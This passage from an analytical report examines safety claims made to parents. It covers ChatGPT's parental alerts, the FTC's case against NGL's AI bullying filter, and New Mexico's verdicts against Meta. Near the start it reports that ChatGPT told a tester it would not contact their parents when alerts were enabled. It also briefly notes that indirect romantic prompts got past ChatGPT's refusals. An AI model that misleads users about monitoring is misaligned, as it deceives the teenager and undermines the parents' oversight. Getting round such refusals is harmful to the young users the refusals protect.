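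ChatGPT also misled at least one tester about the alerts. On a linked account with alerts switched on, it replied that it would not contact the tester's parents. A teenager who believes this may be more open with ChatGPT, and the alerts may then catch more. But if OpenAI does contact her mother, she will probably feel tricked, and next time she may use an account her mother doesn't know about.

### Who did the testing

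The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses on its assessment page that it receives funding from makers of some of the products it evaluates. OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. OpenAI also consulted Common Sense Media about the 2025 parental controls and published a quotation from Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, calling them "a good starting point". In January 2026, Common Sense Media announced that OpenAI was supporting its proposed California ballot measure on AI safety for young people.

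These ties would give the institute a reason to be lenient, but it gave ChatGPT its worst rating. The institute also has a reason to be harsh, since an advocacy group gets more attention for finding danger than for finding none. OpenAI saw a draft and could correct factual errors, but had no say over the rating.

FOSI, which also has ties to technology companies, found some of the same weaknesses when it tested the 2025 controls with a simulated teenage account. *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* raised concerns about how ChatGPT established age and how long its settings took to take effect.

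### What parents know and do

Parents' reactions matter only if their children use chatbots, and many children do. In the institute's 2026 survey, 67% of children aged 9 to 17 had used one, and 40% of all children surveyed mentioned ChatGPT.

There is no public count of parents who have linked an account. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, listed this number among the things OpenAI had yet to disclose. They expected few families to benefit from the controls, because experience with social media suggested that most people don't understand or adopt such tools. They gave no figures, and most parents in the Australian survey did use some kind of parental control. But ChatGPT's controls take more effort than many, because a parent needs their own account and the teenager has to agree to the link.

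Low take-up limits the benefit of the alerts more than it limits the harm from overconfidence. Parents who have never heard of ChatGPT for Teens can't relax because of it, and those who link accounts may relax but also get the alerts. The worst case is a parent who hears that ChatGPT now has strong protections for teenagers, watches less as a result and never links the accounts. OpenAI's statement that the product should be safe even without parental controls may encourage this, although the company presumably meant to reassure parents that unlinked teenagers still had some protection.

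It is hard to guess how much parents would believe such a statement. In FOSI's survey of families, parents tended to trust the controls they used but not the technology companies that provided them. Parents may trust the teen mode a lot if they see it as one of their own controls, but most will probably discount it if they see it as a company's promise.

OpenAI and its critics give parents much the same advice. OpenAI recommends that parents talk with their teenagers about AI. Torney, quoted in the 2025 announcement, called for "ongoing conversations", clear family rules and active involvement. Tom Siegel, who heads the institute, told Fried that parents can't "outsource taking care of our kids to a tech product". But paediatricians also tell parents to keep watching children who take swimming lessons, and many parents of toddlers still consider swimming ability more important than supervision.

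Parents who link accounts still learn little about how their children use ChatGPT. They can see which settings are on, but they can't read conversations or see what their child is doing at the moment. To learn more, they have to look at the child's screen or ask. Parents who feel that linking accounts has dealt with the problem may stop doing either.

### When no alert comes

Parents who link their account to their teenager's will rarely get an alert. The teenager may be fine, or may have had a dangerous conversation that OpenAI's software missed, that its reviewers judged not serious enough for an alert, or that took place while the teenager was logged out or using another chatbot. Parents can't tell which of these is true, and they are likely to assume the teenager is fine.

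How much a quiet month should reassure him depends on how reliable the alerts are. Let p be the chance that his daughter has a crisis conversation in a given month, and e the chance that an alert reaches him if she does. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that she had one despite the silence is:

p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

Suppose p is 2%.

| Chance that a crisis triggers an alert (e) | Chance of a crisis after a quiet month | Chance of at least one after a quiet year |
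|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 22% |
| 20% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 2% |

A lack of alerts is good evidence that a teenager is not in crisis if the alerts catch 90% of crises, but almost no evidence if they catch 20%. A father who believes the figure is 90% when it is actually 20% will think, after a year without an alert, that there is a 2% chance he has missed something, when the chance is about 18%. The last column simplifies by treating each month as separate, though a teenager in trouble one month is more likely to be in trouble the next.

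The break-even model shows how much less vigilant the father can become before his daughter is less safe than she was without alerts. If he used to catch 60% of dangerous conversations and now relies on alerts alone, the alerts have to catch more than 60% for her to be safer. If he still catches 40% of the conversations the alerts miss, they have to catch more than a third. An alert counts only if it comes in time to help, so the one that took three days should probably count as a miss.

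Most parents probably catch much less than 60%, so weaker alerts could still help their children. Suppose a parent learned of dangerous conversations only when the child mentioned them, and the child mentioned 15%, about the share of British children who told an adult after seeing harmful content. Alerts that caught 20% would leave that child better off even if the parent stopped listening. Alerts also work at night and don't require a teenager to raise a painful subject.

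OpenAI could catch more crises by sending alerts on weaker evidence, but it would also send more false ones. For example, if 20 of 1,000 linked teenagers have a crisis conversation in a month, a system that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will send 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones. Parents who receive a few false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, and teenagers may stop confiding in anyone. Human reviewers can filter out most false alerts, but they take time, and a critic quoted by Engadget doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly.

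OpenAI could easily remove some of the ambiguity. It could message parents when identity checks are complete and alerts can begin. The institute also asks it to publish what triggers an alert and how long one should take. If OpenAI added the share of test conversations that produced an alert, parents could judge how much the absence of an alert means. A monthly "no alerts" message would probably make things worse, because it would encourage parents to treat the lack of an alert as a finding that their child is safe.

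### How to measure false confidence

The institute tested the safeguard but didn't measure what parents believed about the alerts or whether they had begun to watch less, so its warning about "false confidence" is still a prediction. On the day of the launch, before anyone had tested the product, Torney and Radesky similarly predicted that unreliable alerts could give parents "a false sense of safety". Both predictions are plausible, given what happened with drivers and swimming lessons, but no published study seems to have checked either against the behaviour of parents who use ChatGPT's controls.

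An experiment could test whether the controls, or the way OpenAI describes them, make parents less vigilant. Researchers would randomly divide families who are about to link their accounts into three groups. Parents in the first group would see OpenAI's usual description of the controls. Parents in the second would get the same controls with an equally short description of what the alerts cover, how often they work in tests, and why the absence of an alert doesn't mean nothing is wrong. The third group would wait three months before linking, while their teenagers kept the default protections. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the wording, and comparing either with the third would show the effect of having the controls. Delaying alerts for a teenager already at risk would be wrong, so the researchers would have to screen families carefully or leave out the third group.

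Before the accounts are linked and again three months later, researchers would ask each parent how often in the past week they had looked at their child's screen or talked about the child's chats. They would ask the teenager the same questions separately, since parents and teenagers often disagree about what happens at home. They would also ask parents to imagine ten teenagers telling ChatGPT that they wanted to die, and to estimate how many of those teenagers' parents would get an alert within an hour. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of parents who check each week, the study would need about 385 families in each group, plus extra for dropouts.

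Meanwhile, the researchers would measure how many alerts arrive by running scripted conversations on accounts linked days earlier. OpenAI's reviewers must not know which accounts are tests. The lighter study is a good model because it measured both how well the mechanism stopped children and how their parents reacted to it. Parents have false confidence if they think eight in ten crises would trigger an alert when only two would. If they also check less than parents who read the plainer description, the wording has made them less vigilant.

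Three months might be too short. The drivers with partial automation became more distracted over several weeks in which little went wrong, and parents may stop checking only after many quiet months. Researchers could follow the families for a year to see whether even parents who had read the plain description checked less over time. If they did, better wording would not be enough, and OpenAI would have to make the alerts more reliable or find a way to keep parents involved.

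## The NGL app's claim that AI filtered out bullying

OpenAI admits on its help page that its alerts may miss some dangers. NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, advertised its safeguards much more confidently, calling itself a "safe space for teens" and saying that "world class AI content moderation" filtered out harmful messages. In July 2024 the Los Angeles District Attorney and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sued NGL Labs and its founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo.

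### What NGL promised and what it knew

A teenager using NGL would post a link on Instagram or Snapchat with a prompt such as "Send me anonymous messages!", and anyone who followed the link could reply anonymously. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), fewer than 1,000 people downloaded the app in its first six months. NGL then began sending users automated messages that seemed to come from friends, such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did". Millions of people downloaded the app in June and July 2022. Users who wanted to know who had written to them could pay up to $9.99 a week for NGL Pro, which gave only hints, such as the sender's type of phone.

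NGL particularly wanted schoolchildren as users. It gave the app a 12+ rating in Apple's App Store, never asked new users their age, and looked for popular pupils to promote it. In March 2022, while NGL was doing this, Snapchat banned all anonymous messaging apps because it had concluded that even with safeguards they "pose risks for abuse that are impossible to mitigate at an acceptable level".

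The FTC alleged that NGL also knew its filter was failing. Journalists who tested the app found that it let through "You're fat", "Everyone hates you" and threatening messages with a knife emoji, although NGL said its software understood emojis. NGL reviewed several of the journalists' reports and received hundreds of complaints from parents, children and teenagers, but kept making the same claims. One complainant said that a friend had attempted suicide because of the app. NGL may have caused some of the distress itself, since Figueiredo wrote that he thought many harassment complaints "come from fake questions lol".

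No court tested these allegations, because the defendants settled without admitting or denying them. The Verge Today reports that Figueiredo called many of the claims about the ages of NGL's users "factually incorrect". The complaint gives no figure for how much bullying the filter stopped. If it had caught 95% of a million abusive messages, 50,000 would still have got through, enough to produce hundreds of complaints. But "Everyone hates you" is among the easiest messages for a bullying filter to catch.

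### The order and what has happened since

NGL and its founders agreed to pay $4.5 million for refunds and a $500,000 civil penalty. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) also permanently bars them from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18. Kestenbaum, Haberman and Otto (2024) point out in *FTC Order Bans Anonymous Messaging App from Serving Minors* that the FTC had never before required a business to keep minors off an online service. NGL must ask users for their month and year of birth, without hinting that younger people will lose anything, and turn away those who say they are under 18. It doesn't have to check the answers, so a fourteen-year-old can still get in by lying.

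The order forbids the defendants from misrepresenting "that cyberbullying will be completely or mostly filtered out" by moderation or AI, or misrepresenting what any AI can do. This is a ban on false claims, so NGL could still advertise a filter that stopped most bullying, although a parent could rely too heavily on that filter too.

The FTC's public record of the case shows no change to the order, but NGL has changed hands. Silberling (2025), in *Anonymous messaging app NGL was acquired by ‘EarnPhone’ startup Mode Mobile*, reports that the buyer is a phone-rewards company that makes money by showing users ads. The order covers NGL Labs' "successors and assigns", so a sale shouldn't free the app from the ban, though how far the order binds Mode Mobile itself may depend on how the companies structured the deal. Pulse 2.0's *Mode Acquires Trimbox And QR Code Reader To Expand AI Data Network*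 mentions "Gen Z reach" as something Mode gained from NGL. Gen Z includes both teenagers and adults in their twenties, so the phrase doesn't show that the new owner is breaking the order.

In January 2026 the FTC invited refund claims from people who had paid for NGL Pro and experienced unauthorised charges, which excluded parents who had trusted the filter on the free app. Claims closed on 6 April, and the agency expected to pay refunds during the year.

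The FTC has since set aside its order in another AI case, against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce fake product reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency did this on 22 December 2025 in response to a July 2025 White House plan. The plan told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or remove those that unduly burden AI innovation. The agency now objected to condemning a service merely because people might misuse it.

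The NGL order looks less likely to be undone than the Rytr order. The FTC could cancel the Rytr order itself, but it would have to ask a court to change the NGL order. The FTC also accused NGL of making false statements, not just of selling something that others might misuse. All five commissioners voted to bring the NGL case, including Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025.

### How the law reads NGL's words

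The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, which the FTC (2016) explains as likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product. The company need not have meant to deceive anyone.

To apply the test to NGL, the FTC must first decide what the words conveyed. A parent could reasonably take "filter out harmful language and bullying" to mean that the filter stops most bullying, and certainly the obvious kind, even if it doesn't promise to catch every insult. If bullying was common on the app, as the complaint alleges, the claim was likely to mislead.

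A company can also mislead by describing a filter's strengths and omitting a weakness that would change the overall impression. NGL's website had a "Safety Center" with a page offering help to parents whose child was bullied. NGL might have argued that it had told parents on this page that bullying could happen, but the FTC treated the page as evidence that the company knew about the harm.

Even a plain warning may not help if parents are unlikely to see it. The order against NGL requires certain disclosures about subscription charges to be "unavoidable", and rules out any that consumers have to click a link to read. If regulators applied the same standard to ChatGPT's parental alerts, OpenAI could not rely on a separate help page to explain what the alerts miss. However, the order binds only NGL and its associates, and this requirement concerns payments, not safety.

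When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. NGL addressed parents on its safety page and teenagers almost everywhere else. A parent probably knows that software makes mistakes, but may not know how well a bullying filter works or be able to test it, because the messages arrive on the child's phone. A thirteen-year-old may take "safe space" more literally than an adult would. Under the 1983 statement, a claim need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

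The law gives more leeway to puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously, such as "the best coffee in town". "World class" would probably be puffery on its own. The claim that software filters out bullying is different, because anyone with access to the app can test it by sending insults. The FTC wrote in its guidance to businesses about the case that AI-related claims "aren't puffery", which is too broad as a general rule but correct for this claim.

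"Safe space for teens" is more of a borderline case. It's vague, but parents care a great deal about safety and may well take it seriously. The FTC quoted the phrase repeatedly, yet its deception charge over safety concerned only NGL's claims about AI moderation. Proving that a filter lets insults through is easier than proving that a place isn't safe. OpenAI's "Stronger protections, on by default" would raise a similar difficulty. Someone could test whether the protections were on by default, but "stronger" depends on which protections are compared and with what.

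### Evidence before the claim

A company can break the law by making a claim without adequate evidence, even if nobody has shown the claim to be false. The FTC (1984) explained in its policy statement on substantiation that a company must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it, because consumers assume that the company has some reason for what it tells them. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the company must have those tests.

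The FTC first set out the factors that determine how much evidence is reasonable in a case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. Davis+Gilbert list them as the type of claim and product, the benefits of a truthful claim, how easily the company could gather evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, and how much evidence experts would expect. Arnold & Porter (2011) note that claims about health and safety usually require "competent and reliable scientific evidence".

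By these factors, NGL needed good evidence. A false claim could expose children to serious harm, and a test would have been cheap. The company could have taken several thousand real messages, had people who didn't know the filter's verdict mark the abusive ones, and counted how many the filter caught. The messages would have needed to include emojis and slang, since NGL claimed the filter understood both, and the company would have needed to repeat the test as slang changed. But the FTC accused NGL of making a false claim, not an unsupported one, and the settlement did not establish how much evidence a claim about a bullying filter requires.

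Two other FTC cases involved more specific claims about AI detection tools. In 2024 the agency accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of overstating what they could detect. One school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general writing. An exact number gives customers more information than "world class" does, but it also makes an unsupported claim easier to challenge.

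Legally, NGL would have needed evidence of how well its filter worked, but not of how parents reacted to its advertising. A company could therefore have excellent evidence that its filter stops half of all bullying and still leave some children worse off because their parents no longer check. If it also advertised that children who use the app are safer, it would arguably need evidence about how those children fare at home.

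### Why nobody had to prove that parents relaxed

A claim is material if it is likely to affect consumers' conduct or decisions. Conduct includes how people use a product as well as whether they buy it, so a mother who would have let her son download NGL anyway, but who reads his messages less often because of the filter, has changed her conduct. The FTC didn't have to find such a parent, because it must show that a claim is material but "need not prove actual injury to consumers" (Fair, 2019).

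The FTC may not need direct evidence that NGL's claim about its filter was material. Under its 1983 statement, the agency presumes that an express claim is material, since a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers don't care about. It also presumes this of claims that significantly involve health or safety, because reasonable people usually care about those. NGL's claim met both conditions. In its guidance, the agency also says that NGL used the claim to reassure parents who were wary of anonymous messaging.

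A company can try to rebut the presumption. NGL, for example, might have shown that teenagers downloaded the app because their friends had it, and that hardly any parents visited the safety page. That would have been a serious argument about what most users noticed, but less persuasive about the wary parents the page addressed.

The FTC can stop a deceptive safety claim without measuring whether it made anyone less vigilant. It has to show only that the claim is false or unsupported and likely to matter to people. That standard is sensible if the aim is to stop misleading claims before children get hurt. But the NGL case is not evidence that advertising made parents less vigilant, because nobody measured their vigilance.

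### Reduced supervision as an injury

By statute, the FTC can call a practice unfair, as opposed to deceptive, only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The agency applied this test to NGL's marketing to children and teenagers, saying that cyberbullying and other abuse had harmed them, but it didn't argue that parents had become less careful.

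Reduced supervision would be hard to count as an injury by itself. If a father reads fewer of his daughter's messages and nothing bad happens, he has only saved time. The added risk to his daughter is a stronger basis for an unfairness claim, because a significant risk of concrete harm counts as substantial injury under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness. The agency would need evidence of how much less parents watched and how much that raised the risk. It would also have to weigh the filter's protection, much as the break-even model does. If the filter prevented more harm than the lost supervision caused, it might pass the unfairness test, but exaggerated advertising for it could still be deceptive.

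Parents' reduced vigilance is more relevant to whether families could have avoided the harm. NGL could have argued that parents were free to forbid the app or check their child's phone, but that argument is weak if the company had told them its AI was already dealing with the bullying. The FTC's complaint says the harms "were not reasonably avoidable" but doesn't explain why.

The agency also has political reasons to be careful when it uses its unfairness powers to protect children. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. According to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), the Washington Post warned of a "great national nanny", and Congress then curbed the agency's powers. In the NGL case, Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, supported the settlement but wrote separately that offering anonymous messaging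 to minors isn't always unfair. A mental health app might have good reasons to offer it, and Ferguson thought wider limits could conflict with teenagers' right to free speech.

Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the Rytr reversal as a move away from cases that rest mainly on speculation about later misuse. The FTC may find a prediction that parents will become less vigilant just as speculative unless someone has measured whether they do.

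### What a parent would have to prove

Parents can't sue under the FTC Act, so they have to use state law, which often requires more of them than of a regulator. The Los Angeles District Attorney sued NGL under two California consumer laws without having to show that any particular person had believed the claims. A private plaintiff suing under the same laws must have lost money or property because of the deception and, in a false advertising case, must generally have relied on it. Most parents would not meet the first requirement, because NGL was free to download. A parent who had paid for a subscription because of a safety claim would have a stronger case, but the legal injury would be the money spent rather than the reduced supervision.

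Personal injury claims could address parental supervision more directly. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, someone who carelessly gives false information may be liable if another person reasonably acts on it and physical harm results. This applies even when the victim is a third person whom the giver should have expected to be in danger. A case in which a father stopped checking because of a company's claim, and his daughter then came to harm, would fit the rule fairly well. States differ in how they apply the rule, and it may not cover distress without physical harm.

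American law largely protects online services from liability for what their users write, but that protection doesn't always cover a company's own promises. Kristin Bride, whom the FTC thanked for her help with the NGL case, had sued the anonymous messaging app Yolo after her sixteen-year-old son received abusive messages on it and died by suicide. Yolo had told users that it would ban bullies and reveal who they were. In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed the claims about that promise to proceed but rejected those about the app's design.

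Even then, a parent would have to show that closer supervision would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose a father used to catch 60% of dangerous episodes and now catches 40%. Of every 100 episodes, 60 now end in harm, and he would once have caught 20 of those. The chance that his earlier level of supervision would have prevented the harm in any one case is therefore one in three, which is too low where a plaintiff must show that this was more likely than not. If he had stopped checking altogether, the chance would be 60%, which would meet that standard.

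Courts decide based on each family's facts, so a father who used to read his daughter's messages every night might persuade a jury that he would have noticed weeks of abuse. Most families would have much weaker proof. A state can avoid this problem by suing under its own consumer law, as New Mexico did when it won its verdict against Meta.

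## New Mexico's trial of Meta over its safety statements

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 after state agents posing as children opened accounts and documented the sexual solicitations they received. The state accused Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, of telling the public its platforms were safe for children while its own staff warned that they weren't. NGL settled before any court tested the claims against it, but Meta went to trial, where a jury heard both sides.

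### What the state accused Meta of

The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026 and covered two claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. The state alleged that Meta had made false or misleading statements, and that it had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices by taking unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience.

Associated Press (2026) reports that jurors considered specific statements about safety by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and Meta's global head of safety Antigone Davis. They also considered Meta's failure to enforce its ban on users under 13, the way its algorithms promoted harmful content, and the prevalence of posts about teenage suicide.

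A company can also break this law by omitting a material fact, according to the state's model jury instruction, published by NMOneSource. The state alleged, among other omissions, that Meta had not fully disclosed the dangers of social media addiction. The instruction, which also covers false statements, lets the judge explain the phrase "tends to deceive". As in an FTC case, the test is whether a statement is likely to deceive, so the state didn't have to start by showing that a parent had believed Zuckerberg.

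Much of the evidence about what Meta knew appears in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which Judge Bryan Biedscheid issued in August after a second phase of the trial. A 2018 internal report described features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". A June 2019 internal document on inappropriate contact with children found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the feature that suggests people a user may know was responsible for 80% of the contacts between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use.

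The 26% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of Instagram users were teenagers. In New Mexico in March 2024, about 16% of monthly users aged 13 or over were under 18. If the share was similar across Instagram in 2019, the software was recommending teenagers to groomers considerably more often than if it had picked users at random. The 18.3% is less serious than it sounds, because a teenager can show behaviour associated with a problem without having one. Still, parents would probably have wanted to know both figures.

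Meta did publish estimates of how common rule-breaking content is on its platforms, in its Community Standards Enforcement Reports. Biedscheid found that these reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users or correct what Meta had misrepresented elsewhere. The reports were also hard to find. Meta's home page had no direct link to the part of the site that held them, and app users had to open a menu, then the help section, then the community guidelines.

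Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness, testified that the reports assess Meta against its own ability to detect problems, and so don't tell teenagers how often users encounter suicide content or sexual exploitation. If 1,000 teenagers each received a sexual message from an adult and Meta's software recognised 200 of the messages, a report that counted only those 200 would be accurate, but a parent who took it for the total would think the danger was a fifth of its true size. An AI company could mislead parents in the same way by publishing how many dangerous conversations its software had flagged.

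Instagram's Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see, were a smaller part of the dispute over Meta's safety statements. Biedscheid treated them as protections worth keeping and did not find that Meta had oversold them.

### How the jury arrived at $375 million

Jurors found that Meta had wilfully broken the law 37,500 times under each of the two claims, or 75,000 times in total. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, according to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026). The state had also applied the $5,000 maximum under both claims, but it counted all 207,800 teenage users it attributed to New Mexico.

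To count violations, jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the alleged risks, or would not have used them if they had been. Taken literally, the verdict means this was true of about 18% of the state's teenage users.

Juror Linda Payton told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers. Quartz reports that a juror described the number to a local newspaper as an estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected, which is a looser test than the one in the instruction. The number should therefore not be treated as a measurement. To measure the real number, researchers would have to show some teenagers an honest account of the risks before they signed up and see how many still did.

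The instruction also left out the effect on supervision. A girl who would have used Instagram regardless of what Meta disclosed was not counted, even if her mother would have read her messages every night had she known how Instagram recommended accounts. In the break-even model's terms, the jury was estimating extra use, so it could reach its verdict without deciding anything about vigilance.

Biedscheid reserved for himself the decisions on whether the platforms were a public nuisance and whether Meta had to change them. He largely kept evidence of statewide harm out of the first phase so that it wouldn't confuse the jury.

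### Meta's defence

Meta's lawyers told the jury that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, but acknowledged that some gets through. One of the lawyers, Kevin Huff, argued that Meta invests in safety because it is right and good for business. He said the company designs its apps to connect friends and family, not predators. Meta's executives accepted that "problematic use" exists, though the company has not agreed that people can be addicted to social media. After the verdict, a spokesperson said Meta is "clear about the challenges" of finding bad actors and harmful content.

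Meta's admission that it could not remove everything is a good answer to the charge that it promised perfect safety. The admission was true, since no platform with hundreds of millions of users could do so. But it did not tell parents whether their child's chance of meeting something dangerous was closer to one in a thousand or one in five, and those odds call for very different amounts of supervision. Meta's staff had figures that would have given parents a better estimate, so the admission helps Meta less than it would help a company that knew no more than its customers.

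In the second phase, Meta argued that studies had not definitively shown that social media damages mental health. It presented evidence that more American teenagers used YouTube (73%) or TikTok (57%) daily than Instagram (50%). A witness for the state named Snapchat as the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish a victim's nude pictures. Meta also said that a shortage of police resources was a separate cause of the exploitation.

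Biedscheid agreed that many things affect teenagers' mental health and that other companies shared the blame, and he reduced what Meta had to pay to reflect those companies' share. But he preferred the state's experts on causation. One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media.

Ward had adjusted the results of a state survey for other influences the survey recorded. Such a survey can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time on it, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. The figure also covers social media as a whole, so even if it is exactly right, it doesn't measure how much harm came from Meta's platforms, let alone from Meta's statements about them.

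### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, a federal law from the 1990s, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, the state avoided this restriction by basing its case on Meta's own designs and statements instead of suing Meta as a publisher.

The court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, Tech Policy Press reports. In August 2026 Biedscheid rejected it again, for the nuisance claim, because the state wanted to hold Meta responsible for its features and not for users' posts. He found no binding decision on similar facts and relied on rulings from other courts. In one, a federal appeals court allowed a case over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and, the plaintiffs said, encouraged dangerous behaviour.

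Critics think this distinction lets states punish platforms indirectly for speech. Reason (2026) calls the verdict "a way around Section 230" and warns that it gives authorities a new means of penalising companies for what users say. The objection is strongest against complaints about algorithms, since an algorithm that recommends posts is hard to separate from the posts themselves. It is much weaker against complaints about safety claims, because Meta's executives chose their own words and the company could have avoided that charge by describing the risks accurately, without deleting any posts. The jury heard both kinds of complaint together, so nobody can say what it would have awarded for the statements alone.

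Biedscheid limited his order because of Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He agreed with the state that autoplay, endless scrolling and recommendation algorithms contribute to compulsive use, but did not restrict them because changing them would directly affect how Meta presents content. He also thought it unfair to restrict one company when its competitors use the same features.

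### What the judge ordered

On 6 August 2026 Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance in New Mexico. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treating young people. Together with the jury's penalty, the total is $942 million. Meta had argued that a court should stop a factory from polluting without demolishing the factory. Biedscheid used the same comparison to justify a long list of changes that must stay in place for five years.

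Meta must limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two platforms, or about three hours a day, and stop most notifications to them at night and during school hours. Adults may not message teenagers they have no connection to. Teenagers' accounts must start with protective settings, and a teenager generally needs a parent's approval to change them. Requiring approval at least involves parents in the decision again, whereas a teenager can unlink a ChatGPT account from a parent's alone.

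The order also requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised conversations between its AI chatbots and users under 18. Biedscheid was unimpressed that Meta seemed surprised when users didn't treat its chatbots as instructed, even though it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get round its safety tools. He thought any company should expect teenagers to misuse a chatbot. Preventing all such conversations is difficult, though, as the indirect romantic prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals show.

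Biedscheid called accurate disclosure a "centerpiece" of the remedy, partly because it was the best he could do about the features he felt unable to change. Meta must show New Mexico users a banner with links to its safety information, at least once a week for those under 18 and at least once a month for adults. New users under 18 must also see a screen every day for their first 30 days that explains, for example, how to reset an algorithm that keeps showing them the same kind of content. Meta must also fund a statewide campaign, and the state can edit all of this material. Biedscheid did not want the material to frighten people, but he also ruled out "mere glossy advertisements" for Meta's products.

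This is better than leaving the information three menus deep. But the banner relies on links, and people who see the same message every week may learn to dismiss it automatically, as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Parents who don't use Facebook or Instagram won't see it, although the campaign may reach them.

The campaign will publicise Meta's parental controls as well as the risks, and it could reassure parents too much if it doesn't explain what the controls miss. Biedscheid asked for a "straightforward presentation" of both risks and tools, which resembles the advice that safety researchers gave about cigarette lighters. Meta must report twice a year on its compliance, but not on whether parents understood the campaign or changed what they do. The fund sets aside $9 million for carrying out and evaluating the programmes it pays for. A small part of that could pay for a survey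 of parents in New Mexico and, for comparison, Arizona, before the banners start and a year later.

### Whether parents relied on what Meta said

Torrez praised the verdict for holding Meta accountable for "misleading parents", according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026). But the jury instruction focused on what Meta had represented to adolescents.

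Biedscheid came closer to the question of vigilance in August, when he wrote that parents, teachers and others all have a part in keeping children safe, and that Meta had hindered them in their "protective roles" by failing to provide accurate, accessible information. He cited the jury's verdict in support, but no evidence that any parent had relied on a particular statement or had supervised a child less because of one. A parent may still have described such a thing in court, since his findings draw on only part of many weeks of testimony.

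He did cite Eric Crites, a victim's father who runs a school in Santa Fe. Crites testified that someone had sextorted his son on Instagram when the boy was 15, and that the aftermath had caused "a lot of rupture in the family". The New Mexico First Judicial District Court used this testimony to show how such crimes affect families. Its findings don't mention what Crites had believed about Instagram beforehand or how closely he had been watching his son.

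The judge's reasoning is also more about ignorance of the dangers than about false reassurance from safeguards. A mother may fail to check her son's messages because she has never heard of sextortion, or because she has heard of it and thinks Meta's software stops it. Only in the second case has a safeguard made her less vigilant. A description of the crime would help her in the first case, but in the second she needs to know how often the software fails.

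Other parents don't believe the companies. Heather Statum, an Albuquerque mother of a 13-year-old girl, told the Associated Press after the ruling that she didn't think any of the companies' protections "actually works", and that her daughter found her too strict (Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). She was not a witness, and an interview with one mother after months of bad publicity for Meta is weak evidence. But the parents in FOSI's survey also tended to distrust technology companies. If parents in New Mexico were similar, many of them would have discounted what Zuckerberg said. The verdict is good evidence that a jury thought Meta had misled the public, but it doesn't establish how many parents believed Meta's statements.

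### The appeal and other state cases

Meta said it would appeal the jury's verdict and the August ruling. Source NM reported that month that Torrez expected the appeals to take "months, if not years" and planned to ask Biedscheid to make Meta pay in the meantime. The five-year period for the changes began with the judgment but pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond. Huamani and Schuettler note that the company has no deadline for introducing the new measures, so teenagers in New Mexico could wait a long time for some of them.

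New Mexico won a separate case against Meta, over Facebook, in October 2026. Jurors found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. They counted 43,899,720 violations of the same Unfair Practices Act. At $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or roughly $570 per violation.

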